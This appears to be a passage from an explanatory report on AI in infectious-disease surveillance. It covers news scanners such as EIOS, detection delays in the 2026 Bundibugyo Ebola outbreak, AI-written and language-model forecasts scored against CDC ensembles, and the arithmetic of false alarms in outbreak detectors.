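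The team reported 20 signals in those two weeks, and 16 of them appeared in EIOS on the day of screening. The short list contained 15 of these, and the long list contained all 16. The other four signals reached the team through restricted official channels or emails.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 56 | More than 1,000 |
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals captured the same day | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
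| Articles per signal | About 76 | About 2,200 |

The long list produced one extra signal for 34,408 extra articles. With only 20 signals, a difference of one could easily be chance. The long list also captured signals a median of half a day earlier. The paper's summary gives the increase in reading as 35-fold, but the article counts, which are the same in the summary and the full text, work out to about 31-fold.

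The result supports using a short list when a team of six officers reads everything itself. It is weaker evidence about EIOS 2.0, which came out two years later. A language model could read 35,546 articles at little cost, so the number of articles would matter less than how many items the model passed on to the officers and whether it kept the one signal that the short list missed. The institute could check both by repeating the two-week comparison with the new version.

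The researchers found some problems that a better filter would not fix. In December 2023, 21 of the 56 sources were inactive. EIOS had marked only five of them as inactive; the other 16 had produced no articles since before July. For months, officers could have taken that silence to mean nothing was happening. The team also had no independent list of outbreaks to compare against. It calculated sensitivity as a share of the signals it had reported itself, so an outbreak that everyone missed would not have lowered the score.

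Officers found EIOS easy to use for spotting signals but poor for recording and following them up. Only two of the six agreed that signals from EIOS led to public-health action, though officers differed on whether telling a ministry counted as action. The team reported 223 signals over six months, and 27 of them came up at the weekly national teleconference where German health officials discuss current threats.

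South Korea offers better evidence of early warning. From June to October 2023, its disease control agency used EIOS to find 425 events in 99,945 articles, roughly one for every 235. It found eight of these events an average of 20 days before WHO listed them, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*. That lead is useful to a country deciding whether to warn travellers or screen arrivals. But official listings are a slow benchmark, since people at the site of an outbreak may have known about it for weeks.

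Martín-Sánchez and colleagues found only a few evaluations like these. One, by Williams, Koua and colleagues in *BMC Public Health* (2025), comes from WHO's African region, and they cite it for EIOS's performance in detecting health events early. An earlier review, *Implementing epidemic intelligence in the WHO African region* (2021), counted 415 outbreaks that WHO's regional office and its partners detected between 2017 and 2020. In 2026, though, an outbreak in the region spread for months before anyone identified it.

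### The 2026 Ebola outbreak in Congo

Bundibugyo virus is one of several viruses that cause Ebola disease. Scientists first identified it in Uganda in 2007, and it caused an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2012. It has no licensed vaccine or treatment. Congo declared a new outbreak on May 15, 2026. In August Mohamed Janabi, WHO's regional director for Africa, said genetic sequencing dated its start to February (ABC News, *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*, 2026). By November 17 WHO had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths.

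During the first weeks, a news scanner may have had little to find. Janabi said health workers had mistaken some early cases for malaria and typhoid, which are so common in the region that a few more cases would hardly make the news. Many patients also did not look like textbook Ebola cases. Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026) report in *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* that patients in Uganda, where the virus soon spread, mostly had fever and stomach symptoms without obvious bleeding. A filter looking for haemorrhagic illness (illness with severe bleeding) could easily have missed them.

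The deaths of health workers finally drew attention to the outbreak. According to *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, WHO learned on May 5 of unexplained deaths in Mongbwalu, a town in the eastern province of Ituri, where four health workers had died within four days. By then the signal was clear, and verification began.

Detection failed at the provincial laboratory in Bunia, which tested 20 samples with GeneXpert, an automated system that many African countries use to test for Ebola. All came back negative. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Akande, Bright and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test worked as designed, but it was designed for the Zaire species of the virus, which causes most Ebola outbreaks, and could not detect the Bundibugyo species.

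Staff then sent samples about 3,000 kilometres to the national laboratory in Kinshasa, which had broader tests and could sequence the virus's genes. The laboratory identified Bundibugyo virus within 16 hours, on May 14, nine days after WHO heard about the deaths. Sequencing took less than one of those days. Akande and colleagues think the negative results from the wrong test may also have made doctors less likely to suspect Ebola and more likely to diagnose malaria.

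### Four earlier signals

In the weeks before, BEACON had reported four other clusters or cases in the region resembling viral haemorrhagic fever, the group of diseases that includes Ebola. BEACON's leaders reviewed them in Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*.

| Date | Place | Reported illness | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
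| March 9 | Beni, North Kivu, Congo | One suspected Ebola case | The health ministry acknowledged the case; no laboratory result |
| March 10 | Bokila, Kasaï, Congo | One death after vomiting blood; similar symptoms in several others | Unofficial word of a negative Ebola test; nothing on the others |
| March 30 | Two villages in Burundi, near Congo | 35 people ill, five of whom died | Negative tests for Ebola, Marburg and more than 200 pathogens; sequencing still pending in June |
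| April 22 | Kapoeta East, South Sudan | Three suspected cases | Negative tests for Ebola, Marburg, yellow fever and Rift Valley fever; no cause given |

The four signals in this table were not necessarily missed warnings. Bhadelia and colleagues do not claim that any of them belonged to the Bundibugyo outbreak, and none came from Ituri, where officials first confirmed it. Kasaï is far from Ituri. Common infections can look like haemorrhagic fever, and the region often has clusters that nobody ever diagnoses. Bhadelia and colleagues also don't report how many such signals BEACON would pick up in an ordinary spring, so we can't tell whether four in about six weeks is unusual.

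In each case somebody noticed the illness, BEACON picked it up, and officials or health workers began to investigate, but as far as the public record shows, nobody established a cause. A result reported as "negative for Ebola" also needs care after what happened in Bunia, because outsiders cannot know whether the test would have detected Bundibugyo unless officials say which one they used. Health ministries may know more than they have published, but officials in neighbouring countries could not use results that were not shared with them.

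Better software at BEACON would have made little difference here. It might have found the same reports a few hours sooner, but the four events lacked a further laboratory test and a published answer.

### Detection in two days?

In October 2026, Etien Luc Koua, who manages emergency intelligence, surveillance and laboratories for WHO in Africa, gave a far more positive account of the region's early warning. Koua said in ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026) that epidemic intelligence had cut the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. Forty-four of the region's 47 countries now use EIOS. In Congo, staff use it daily to look for new signals in provinces with and without known Ebola cases.

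The two-day figure can be correct even though an outbreak that began in February came to WHO's attention only on May 5, some nine to thirteen weeks later. The figure may be an average over many outbreaks, most of them easier to recognise. It may also be measured from a point after the outbreak began. If that point is the first report of unusual deaths, a system can be very fast and still miss months of silent spread.

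Uganda's review of its own response shows that measured detection time depends heavily on when the count starts. The country used the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the first steps of the response. Uganda detected the virus in six days, counting from May 8, when the first known infected person crossed the border. It could use that date because the first cases came from Congo and investigators could trace them. Congo had no such date because nobody observed the first infection there, and scientists had to estimate the start months later from the virus's genes.

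Uganda also detected its outbreak quickly without relying on a news scanner. A patient from Congo sought care at a private hospital in Kampala on May 11 and died on May 14. That day, a community leader alerted the head of the country's health services. Ugandan officials had also heard informally about suspected cases in Ituri, although the two countries shared little data formally. Uganda completed its first response steps by May 16 and had recorded only 20 confirmed cases by early July, five of them from spread within the country. Kayiwa and colleagues credit strong leadership and nearly two decades of experience with Ebola and related viruses. Many outbreaks take longer to detect. In an earlier study of 41 health events in five countries, only 54% met the seven-day target for detection.

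### What mobile phones could add

*Early epidemiological and spatial assessment of the Bundibugyo virus outbreak 2026* (Ebengo, Akilimali and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in November, examined the early spread by combining case and testing records with anonymised phone data on how many people travel between places. Euronews covered it in *Ebola salgını telefon verileriyle incelendi* (2026), under a headline about missed first signals. The study does confirm that the virus had been spreading for weeks before the declaration, but the researchers did not use phone data to find the first cases, and such data cannot show that someone is ill.

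Researchers used mobile phone records to predict where Ebola would spread next. Movements recorded in March, before anyone had recognised the outbreak, strongly predicted which health zones later reported infections, while a zone's population alone did not. Akilimali told Gavi in *Could mobile phone data help predict where Ebola will spread next?*, "What carries the signal is the connection between places, not their size." Public data on travel times also worked fairly well, which matters for countries where phone companies won't share their records.

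If officials had run the analysis on May 15, they could have sent tests and protective equipment to the zones at highest risk before the first patients arrived. But the analysis can help in this way only after a laboratory has identified the outbreak and officials know roughly where it is.

Responders did get something similar a few weeks later. Flowminder (2026), a non-profit organisation that analyses phone data, ranked health zones by how many people had travelled there from the affected parts of Ituri. By June 25, 21 of the 30 highest-ranked zones had confirmed cases, compared with 6 of the next 30. The report came out on June 29, so this mostly shows that the ranking matched cases already on record. But the report also predicted a relatively high risk in Kisangani, a large city and transport hub that had no confirmed cases. Kisangani registered its first case shortly afterwards, and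 the surrounding province had four by July 13, according to Flowminder's next report.

The ranking was less reliable for travel from North Kivu, the province south of Ituri. North Kivu had few recorded cases, but Flowminder warned that poor access to testing probably hid many more. Movement models rely on data about where infected people start their journeys, so gaps in testing make them less reliable too.

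### Where earlier detection would have come from

Ebengo and colleagues estimate that cases doubled about every ten days between early May and June 1. At that rate, the outbreak would have nearly doubled in the nine days between WHO's first notice and the laboratory's result. Detection a month earlier would have meant an outbreak about one-eighth the size. These estimates are rough, because some of the recorded growth may reflect testers catching up with older infections, and nobody knows whether the virus spread as fast in March.

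The nine days were probably the easiest part to shorten. Congo already had tests that could recognise Bundibugyo, but they were in Kinshasa. A suitable test in Bunia could have given an answer within a day or two of the first samples. By the autumn, the country had 19 laboratories that could detect the virus and were processing more than 3,000 tests a day.

The months before May are harder. Someone would have had to suspect that a patient with apparent malaria had something else, take a sample and send it to a laboratory that could test for more than the usual diseases. A scanner cannot raise that suspicion if nobody has voiced it, but it could help with cases that become public and remain unexplained. The German officers had trouble following up signals in EIOS, and all four of BEACON's earlier signals ended without a published cause. Software could keep every such signal open, remind officials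 after two weeks that no cause has been recorded, and show on one map that several neighbouring countries have unexplained haemorrhagic illness. Officials would still have to pay for the next test and publish the result, even if it is negative.

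## Can AI estimate current infections and forecast the coming weeks?

Once a department knows a disease is spreading, it has to plan for next week's patients using counts that are still incomplete. AI can help estimate the missing reports and forecast the weeks ahead. In the winter of 2025–26, forecasting software written by an AI system matched or beat the combined forecasts that CDC publishes for flu, COVID-19 and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus). There is much less evidence that better forecasts lead to better decisions.

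### Estimating the reports still to come

US surveillance of respiratory disease runs one to two weeks behind events, according to Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues (2026), in *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks*. A nowcast is an estimate of the present level of disease that corrects for reports still to come. The simplest formula is:

expected final count = reports so far ÷ share usually received by now

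Suppose a department has 120 reports of flu admissions for last week and, in past weeks, 60% of the final total had arrived by this point. The nowcast is 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200 admissions.

The estimate goes wrong when reporting speed changes. If hospital clerks are on holiday and only 40% of the 200 reports have arrived, the department has 80 reports and the formula gives 133, so flu seems to be falling when it isn't. If new software raises the share to 80%, the department has 160 reports and the formula gives 267. More elaborate nowcasts let the share vary by hospital or time of year, and some add faster data such as emergency visits. They still depend on current delays resembling past ones. They also estimate only the cases that will eventually be reported, so undiagnosed infections need a separate correction.

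Good nowcasts could improve forecasts a great deal. In *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* (2025), Shemetov and Weber, two members of a Carnegie Mellon University forecasting team, gave one of their flu models the corrected counts for recent weeks, which live forecasters could not have had. That model generally beat every other model by a good margin.

### How forecasters make and score a forecast

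CDC runs public forecasting hubs for flu (FluSight), COVID-19 and RSV. Each week, teams from universities, companies and government submit forecasts of hospital admissions in each state for the current week and the next three.

Some forecasting models simulate how a disease spreads between people. Others extend the recent trend or start from the usual level for the time of year, and machine-learning models look for patterns in past seasons and other data. Simple methods are hard to outperform. Shemetov and Weber found that a mix of the last four weeks' trend and historical averages did surprisingly well in 2024–25. Adding emergency-department visits improved their model more than adding Google searches or wastewater data. They had only two normal seasons of hospital data to train on, which is very little for machine learning.

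A forecast should include a prediction interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the actual number. A 90% interval should contain it nine times in ten. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), for example, forecast between 4,100 and 24,000 US flu admissions for the week ending February 28. A range this wide is hard to plan around, but a narrow range is worse if the actual number often falls outside it.

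The hubs score forecasts in a way that balances the two problems. For a single interval, the score is:

interval score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance of the actual number outside the interval

α is the chance that the actual number falls outside the interval, so it is 0.2 for an 80% interval. Suppose one team forecasts 100 to 200 admissions, another forecasts 80 to 250, and 230 patients arrive. The first team scores 100 + 10 × 30 = 400, and the second scores 170. Lower scores are better, so the second team does better with its wider interval. If 150 patients had arrived, the first team would have done better, scoring 100 against the second team's 170.

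The weighted interval score (WIS) is a weighted average of the scores for a forecast's intervals and the error of its median. Teams submit 23 percentiles, which make 11 intervals and a median. Evaluators often divide a model's WIS by that of a baseline that repeats the last observed count. A relative WIS of 0.71 means the model's score was 29% better than the baseline's.

### Why the benchmark is an ensemble

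An ensemble combines many models, typically by taking the median of their forecasts at each percentile. Models make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, and one extreme forecast barely moves the median.

With an ensemble, a department also doesn't have to guess which model will do well. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes InfluPaint, which adapts a method behind AI image generators to fill in the rest of a flu season. In FluSight's live 2023–24 contest, it ranked 24th of 27 models by WIS, and its 90% intervals contained the actual number only 72% of the time. After changes to the model and its training data, it ranked first of 36 by WIS in 2024–25, but 11th by relative WIS, with a score of 0.71. The two rankings may differ because teams can skip weeks. A plain average makes a team that missed difficult weeks look better, while relative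 WIS compares models on forecasts they both made.

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from ten flu seasons, ending with 2024–25. No type of model was consistently best, but the FluSight ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Beating the ensemble is therefore a demanding test for a new method, especially over several seasons.

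### Google's AI-written forecasting software

In 2025 Google researchers reported that an AI system had passed this test for COVID-19. The system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), uses a language model to write forecasting programs (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*). The researchers give the model the data, the scoring rule and sometimes a summary of an existing method. The model writes a program, and ERA runs it on past weeks and calculates its WIS. ERA then chooses a program to revise, usually one with a good score but sometimes one it has explored less, and the model writes a new version. Scores typically stop improving after 300 to 1,000 programs.

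For each forecasting period in the 2024–25 season, ERA selected a program using the previous six weeks of data. Across 52 states and territories, its forecasts had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the COVID-19 hub's ensemble (lower is better). In a separate experiment, 14 programs beat the ensemble, 10 of which were hybrids of two existing methods. That experiment tested dozens of programs on only three forecast dates, so some may have beaten the ensemble by luck.

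The main test was retrospective. The researchers used data available on May 1, 2025, after hospitals had corrected many of their earlier reports, whereas the hub's teams had made their forecasts from the uncorrected figures.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, checked how much this mattered. They grouped the forecasts by how much the latest count available to live forecasters was later revised, then divided Google's weighted interval score (WIS) by the ensemble's. A ratio below 1 means Google did better.

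| Later change in the latest count | Google's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | 1.00 |
| More than 1%, up to 5% | 0.92 |
| More than 5%, up to 10% | 0.95 |
| More than 10%, up to 25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |
| All forecasts | 0.89 |

Google's advantage was largest where the data had changed most and disappeared where they had hardly changed. One forecast date, December 28, 2024, accounted for 28% of the total gain, and holiday reports are especially prone to revision. Bracher and Funk conclude that the corrected data explain virtually all of the 11% improvement. The middle rows are consistent with a small real advantage, but the retrospective test cannot establish one. Matching the ensemble was still impressive for software that an AI system had written.

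Google began submitting live weekly flu forecasts in November 2025 and later added COVID-19 and RSV. By then the system combined several AI-written models instead of choosing one. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that this ensemble consistently matched or outperformed CDC's hub ensembles during the 2025–26 season. Bracher and Funk accept the live result and say that Google's entry topped the leaderboards for all three diseases.

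Nicholas Reich, who runs the public flu and COVID-19 leaderboards, was also an author of the paper and, as Google Research (2026) disclosed, a consultant on Google's project. His multiple roles are less of a concern because the teams submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were known and other researchers can rescore them. Google's flu model was also one of the 37 forecasts in CDC's ensemble in February, so it was compared partly with itself. The result covers only one season, and Bracher and Funk warn that relative performance can vary a lot over time.

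The labour saved may matter more than a few percent of accuracy. Expert teams normally build and adjust these models by hand, which makes it hard to cover every county or a new disease. ERA can explore a set of ideas in hours or days instead of weeks or months, and it did well on RSV despite having little past data. A health department would still need someone to check the input data and notice when the forecasts stopped making sense.

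Another option is a general-purpose forecasting model that needs no training on the disease it forecasts. *Chronos-2* (2026) compared one with RespiCast, ECDC's ensemble, in forecasting rates of respiratory illness in Europe. The model beat the ensemble when forecasting further ahead, particularly for acute respiratory infections. Its developers suggest adding such models to existing ensembles where specialist teams are scarce, which seems sensible because individual models often change rank.

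### Can a language model make the forecast itself?

ERA's language model writes a program that makes the forecast, whereas PandemicLLM, from Johns Hopkins University, uses a language model to forecast directly. Its developers converted data such as recent hospital admissions, public-health policies and new variants into text, then trained the model to predict how COVID-19 admissions would change. This could help when a new variant or rule changes the course of an epidemic before the counts show it.

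HospiMedica's *New AI Tool Accurately Predicts Spread of Infectious Disease* (2025) reported that PandemicLLM significantly outperformed existing methods. But the developers tested it on past periods of the pandemic, not in a live season. Revised data can distort such a test, and a language model's original training data may include information about later events.

PandemicLLM also has a simpler task than the hubs' models. It predicts one of five trends, from a large fall to a large rise, instead of a range of admissions. *EpiEvolve* (2026) tested AI agents on the same five categories, and they chose the right one about 63% of the time on data from 2021 and 2022. To compare the agents with the COVID-19 hub, the paper had to reduce each hub forecast from 23 percentiles to one category, which discards most of the information about uncertainty. The likely direction may be enough for a public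 warning, but a hospital deciding how many beds to open needs a number and a range.

### What do human experts add?

Public-health officials know things that are missing from the data, such as why an earlier season was unusual. In *Beyond Traditional Surveillance*, Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues (2025) tested how well officials forecast. At a workshop on November 20, 2024, 114 officials and disease modellers were asked to predict whether the H1 or H3 type of influenza would cause most cases in Pennsylvania's coming flu season, and what the peak number of hospital admissions would be. They had five minutes for each question.

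H3 caused 40% of cases. The experts had assigned a 25% probability to the range containing that result, compared with 6% from a simple computer model. For peak admissions, the model did slightly better, assigning 7% to the correct range against the experts' 5%. Neither forecast of the peak was much use, since admissions peaked at 4,318 and the highest peak in the previous three seasons had been 1,299.

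The experts were better at ruling out unlikely outcomes. They gave a 3% chance to a peak below 200 admissions, compared with the model's 21%. The model's forecast had some basis in the data, since the 2021–22 peak was only 200, but experts could attribute that low peak to the pandemic. The experts were also overconfident, as their forecasts covered too narrow a range. Hoyt and colleagues suggest collecting expert forecasts and the reasons behind them alongside surveillance data. That seems worth trying, but the study compared experts with a simple model in one state over one season, so it can't show that they would improve a good ensemble.

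Bets from the general public predicted flu less accurately than most FluSight models. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, compared 16 weekly flu markets on the betting site Polymarket with FluSight forecasts in early 2026. The markets ranked in the bottom quarter of FluSight models, and adding them to the ensemble barely improved it. In the first market, traders had put nearly 8% of the probability on impossible totals, below the number of admissions already recorded.

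### How far ahead are forecasts useful?

The hubs forecast no more than three weeks ahead, with good reason. Forecast accuracy generally falls rapidly beyond about a month, according to *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*. Small errors in the growth rate compound, and people may change their behaviour in response to the outbreak.

Even forecasts for the next three weeks are least reliable when hospitals need them most. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, prediction intervals missed the actual number most often on December 30, 2023, around the peak of admissions. CDC also observed lower accuracy during rapid changes in 2025–26. A model that extends the current trend can score well for months and then fail in the two weeks when the trend turns. Departments should therefore ask for scores around past peaks as well as the season's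 average.

Longer outlooks can still help with broad preparation. In August 2025, CDC expected the combined winter peak for flu, COVID-19 and RSV to be within 20% of the previous year's. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that it was, at 16.6 weekly hospitalisations per 100,000 people compared with 19.5 the year before. But CDC had also expected a COVID-19 peak similar to or higher than the previous year's 4.2 per 100,000, and the actual peak was only 2.0. The RSV peak fell about 23%, from 3.9 to 3.0, although CDC counted this as consistent with its 20% range. The outlook was accurate enough for broad planning around total hospital demand, but not for deciding how much of each treatment to order.

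### Which decisions have used forecasts?

The clearest link between forecasting and hospital operations comes from England. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* describes how the UK Health Security Agency worked with healthcare operational managers to choose what to forecast that winter. They chose measures of winter pressure on hospitals, including admissions for COVID-19, flu and RSV. This makes it more likely that managers can use the forecasts, but the evaluation covers their accuracy, not whether they shortened waits or saved lives.

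The US CDC says better flu forecasts can help health officials and hospitals plan and can inform public messages. Its *CFA's Insights for Respiratory Virus Season* says COVID-19 forecasts help decision-makers prepare for surges, but neither source measures these benefits.

Forecasts one to three weeks ahead are most useful for decisions that hospitals can make and reverse quickly, such as changing shifts, opening beds or postponing planned operations. These forecasts come too late for ordering flu vaccine, and they leave little time for a vaccination campaign because protection takes about two weeks to develop. Officials could use them to decide when to send a last reminder to get vaccinated, but most vaccine planning has to rely on past seasons and longer-range forecasts.

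For staffing, the probability of a surge can matter more than the most likely number of patients. Suppose a hospital can book extra nurses for $20,000, and a surge without them would cost it $100,000 in overtime and cancelled operations. If the nurses would prevent all of that cost, booking them saves money on average whenever the chance of a surge is above 20%. A forecast of a 30% chance therefore justifies booking them, even though a surge probably won't happen. A forecast with a slightly better weighted interval score (WIS) changes this hospital's decision only if it moves the estimated chance across 20%.

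A department could measure the benefit by writing down such a rule before winter and recording what staff would have done with and without the forecast. At the end of the season, it could compare the cost of unnecessary bookings with the cost of surges the hospital was unprepared for. The comparison should include the simple baseline of last week's count, because an AI forecast that leads to the same bookings as that baseline has not yet helped the hospital.

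## How many alarms are false, and who checks them?

Most outbreak alarms are false. In England, software raises about 100 alarms a day from emergency visits, doctors' consultations and calls to a health helpline, and epidemiologists judge that only about one in a thousand needs public-health action (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019, *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service*). Outbreaks are rare, and the software checks more than 12,000 separate counts every day, so chance alone produces many alarms. Staff have to look at all of them to find the few that need action.

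### How a detector sets an alarm

A data series is one count followed over time, such as daily visits for vomiting in one county. Most detectors compare the actual count with the expected count, adjust the gap for how much the series normally varies, and raise an alarm if the result passes a threshold (Joshi, 2024, *Alerting Systems are Incompatible with Modern Public Health Data Monitoring*).

CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) is one of the simplest and most widely used methods. It comes in several versions. The one called C2 calculates:

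C2 = (today's count − baseline mean) ÷ baseline standard deviation

The baseline is a period of seven days that ended three days ago. The program raises an alarm if C2 is above 3.

Suppose an emergency department saw 38, 42, 35, 41, 45, 39 and 40 stomach complaints on the seven baseline days, then 46 and 49 on the next two days, and 52 today. The baseline mean is 40 and the standard deviation is about 3.2, so C2 is (52 − 40) ÷ 3.2, or about 3.8, and the alarm goes off.

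The C1 version has no two-day gap. It uses the seven days immediately before today, which include the 46 and the 49. Their mean is 42.1 and their standard deviation is 4.8, so C1 is only 2.1 and there is no alarm, because the first days of the outbreak have raised the baseline. A third version, C3, adds up how far C2 was above 1 on each of the last three days and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 2. It can detect a rise that persists but is too small to notice on any one day.

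EARS needs less than two weeks of past data, so a department can use it on a new series almost immediately. But its seven-day baseline is too short to show seasonal patterns, and a standard deviation calculated from seven numbers is unreliable. An unusually steady week sets the threshold so low that an ordinary day can trigger an alarm.

The Farrington method uses much more history. It fits a regression to several years of weekly counts, allowing for trend and season, and gives less weight to past outbreaks so they don't inflate the expected count. *Requirements and Implementation Challenges of Automated Outbreak Detection Systems* (vom Felde genannt Imbusch, Vietor and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is among the most widely used methods, and that only 7 of 26 European countries had an automated detection system in place.

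*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) tested these methods on simulated data with outbreaks added. The tests included RAMMIE, the regression method England uses for its daily data. The last column of the table applies the false-alarm rates from these tests to a department with 2,000 series.

| Method | Days with a false alarm | False alarms a day in 2,000 series |
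|---|---|---|
| Farrington Flexible | 1.9% | 38 |
| RAMMIE | 4.7% | 94 |
| EARS C1 | 7.8% | 156 |
| EARS C2 | 16.6% | 332 |
| EARS C3 | 18.8% | 376 |

If counts followed a perfect bell curve with a known average and spread, a threshold of three standard deviations would give a false alarm on 0.135% of days. The simulated data were much messier and included seasonal waves such as influenza, and alarms during those waves counted as false. The researchers also ran Farrington and EARS on seven-day totals, which not every department does. England's real alarm rate with RAMMIE is about 0.8%, so the table is better for comparing methods than for predicting workload.

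Farrington Flexible raised the fewest false alarms, but it was also the slowest method and the most likely to miss an outbreak altogether, especially a small one. RAMMIE typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier. Weekly totals smooth out random noise but also dilute a sudden rise.

### What machine learning adds

These methods look for high counts, whatever the cause. A machine-learning model can also learn from past outbreaks. German health departments record which cases belonged to a known outbreak. In *Supervised learning using routine surveillance data improves outbreak detection*, Zacher and Czogiel (2022) used those records to train a model for *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter*, another bacterium that causes food poisoning. The model matched or outperformed an established method that Germany and other European countries use. But it can learn only from outbreaks that people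 found, so it may miss the same kinds that people miss.

Other models look for unusual patterns without a preset description of an outbreak. *AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care* (2025) describes one that groups doctors' notes by similarity and flags groups that differ from the usual mix. In past records, it found a small cluster from February 2020, before the Netherlands confirmed its first COVID-19 case. Such a model could help detect a new disease, provided it doesn't flag dozens of harmless clusters for each one that matters.

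### Why a good detector still gives mostly false alarms

An invented example shows how quickly false alarms accumulate. A department monitors 2,000 series a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, lower than any method in the simulations achieved. One real outbreak occurs each month, and the detector has a sensitivity of 80%.

false alarms a month = 2,000 × 0.005 × 30 = 300

positive predictive value = 0.8 ÷ (300 + 0.8) = 0.27%

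The department could raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate falls to 0.135%. Suppose sensitivity then falls to 50%.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a month | 300 | 81 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.27% | 0.6% |
| Outbreaks found in a year | 9.6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

The higher threshold cuts the work by almost three-quarters and more than doubles the positive predictive value, but the department misses half of its outbreaks. If the department judged the detector by positive predictive value alone, it would think the detector had improved.

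Over a year, the lower threshold finds 3.6 more outbreaks and produces 2,628 more false alarms, or 730 for each extra outbreak. At ten minutes per alarm, each extra outbreak takes about 120 hours of checking, or three weeks of one person's time. That could be worthwhile for catching measles in a school early, but not for a stomach bug outbreak that is nearly over or one that a doctor would have phoned in the same day. Zahid, Sharma and Ahmed (2026), in *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, treat the acceptable threshold as a question of governance. Whoever sets it is deciding how many outbreaks the department will miss, so the choice shouldn't be left to a software default.

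Better sensitivity would barely change the share of alarms that are false. Even if the detector caught every outbreak, its positive predictive value would be only 0.33%, because there is only one outbreak among 60,000 daily checks a month. *Assessing 3 Outbreak Detection Algorithms in an Electronic Syndromic Surveillance System* reports that detectors on a Peruvian navy ship had 100% sensitivity and 97.4% specificity, but a positive predictive value of only 20%. One real outbreak and about four false alarms in three years of weekly checks would produce these figures. One ship can easily handle that many false alarms, but the same rate in each of 2,000 series would burden a health department.

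Published results can therefore look much better than daily experience. Noufaily and colleagues report positive predictive values above 97% for every method, but warn that this means little because every simulated series contained exactly one outbreak. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (2026) combined results from many surveillance systems and found that the systems detected 91% of outbreaks, but only about 30% for Ebola. Those figures measure sensitivity, so a department cannot use them to estimate how many false alarms its staff would have to check.

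Waiting for more data also reduces false alarms. *Syndromic Surveillance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that analysing a week of data instead of a day improves the balance between sensitivity and false alarms but delays the warning. The article also calculates that if each of roughly 3,000 US counties had one system with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about three counties would have a false alarm on any given day.

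### Filtering and ranking alarms

A second program can sort alarms before an expert sees them. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Infectious Diseases* (2025) describes one that researchers built for China's national foodborne-disease system. It estimates the probability that each alarm is a real outbreak, so staff can start with the most likely ones.

Lake and colleagues tested this idea on 67,505 English alarms from 2013 to 2015. Epidemiologists had decided to issue an alert for 62 of them, monitor 380, and take no action on the rest. The researchers trained several classifiers to predict those decisions. The one they recommended put 864 alarms, about 1.3% of the total, in the "alert" or "monitor" groups. These included 54 of the 62 alarms for which epidemiologists had issued an alert, and the classifier put the other eight under "no action".

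The classifier was 99.1% accurate, but a program that dismissed every alarm would have been 99.3% accurate and would have missed every real alert. A more cautious classifier was right about 11 of the 13 alarms it labelled as alerts, but it identified only 11 of the 62 real ones.

The reduction from 67,505 alarms to 864 also overstates how much work the software would save. The classifier's inputs included scores that analysts had already given each alarm and whether they had consulted a senior epidemiologist. That consultation was one of the best predictors of the final decision. Without that first human assessment, the classifier would have had much less information. The answers treated as correct were the epidemiologists' decisions, which may sometimes have been wrong.

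Ranking avoids a fixed threshold. Staff review the most unusual data first and continue for as long as they have time or keep finding something important. *What Can You Really Do with 35,000 Statistical Alerts a Week Anyways?* (Coletta and Zhou, 2019) describes a test of this at CDC, which scored alarms on criteria such as the number of visits, the excess over the expected count and repeated alarms in the same county. The top 5% of alarms averaged 27 visits against an expected 17, while the rest averaged 5 against an expected 3. Coletta and Zhou reviewed the 20 highest-scoring alarms, contacted local sites and found real clusters, including health workers exposed to meningitis bacteria and children exposed to a bat at summer camp, though the sites already knew about some of them.

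Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, had the same problem on a larger scale. By 2023 it was receiving about 3.5 million data points a day on cases, hospital admissions, insurance claims and other measures. An existing method for ranking points by how unusual they were left an average of 14,000 tied for first place. *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams* (Joshi, Townes and colleagues, 2024) describes a new method that reduced the tie to about 21.

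Their program first scores each point by how far it is from the values on nearby days, allowing for how noisy the series usually is. It then takes the highest score in each group of related regions, such as areas in the same state, on each of the surrounding 28 days. It ranks each new point by the share of these scores it exceeds. If a measure often produces high scores on ordinary days, a new point has to be more extreme to stand out.

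Each day for a week, experts reviewed ten points chosen at random from those the old method had ranked equally, then the new method's top ten. They found about four times as many points worth investigating in the new method's list. But the new method's score gives some extra weight to places with larger populations, so a small county needs a more unusual change to reach the top.

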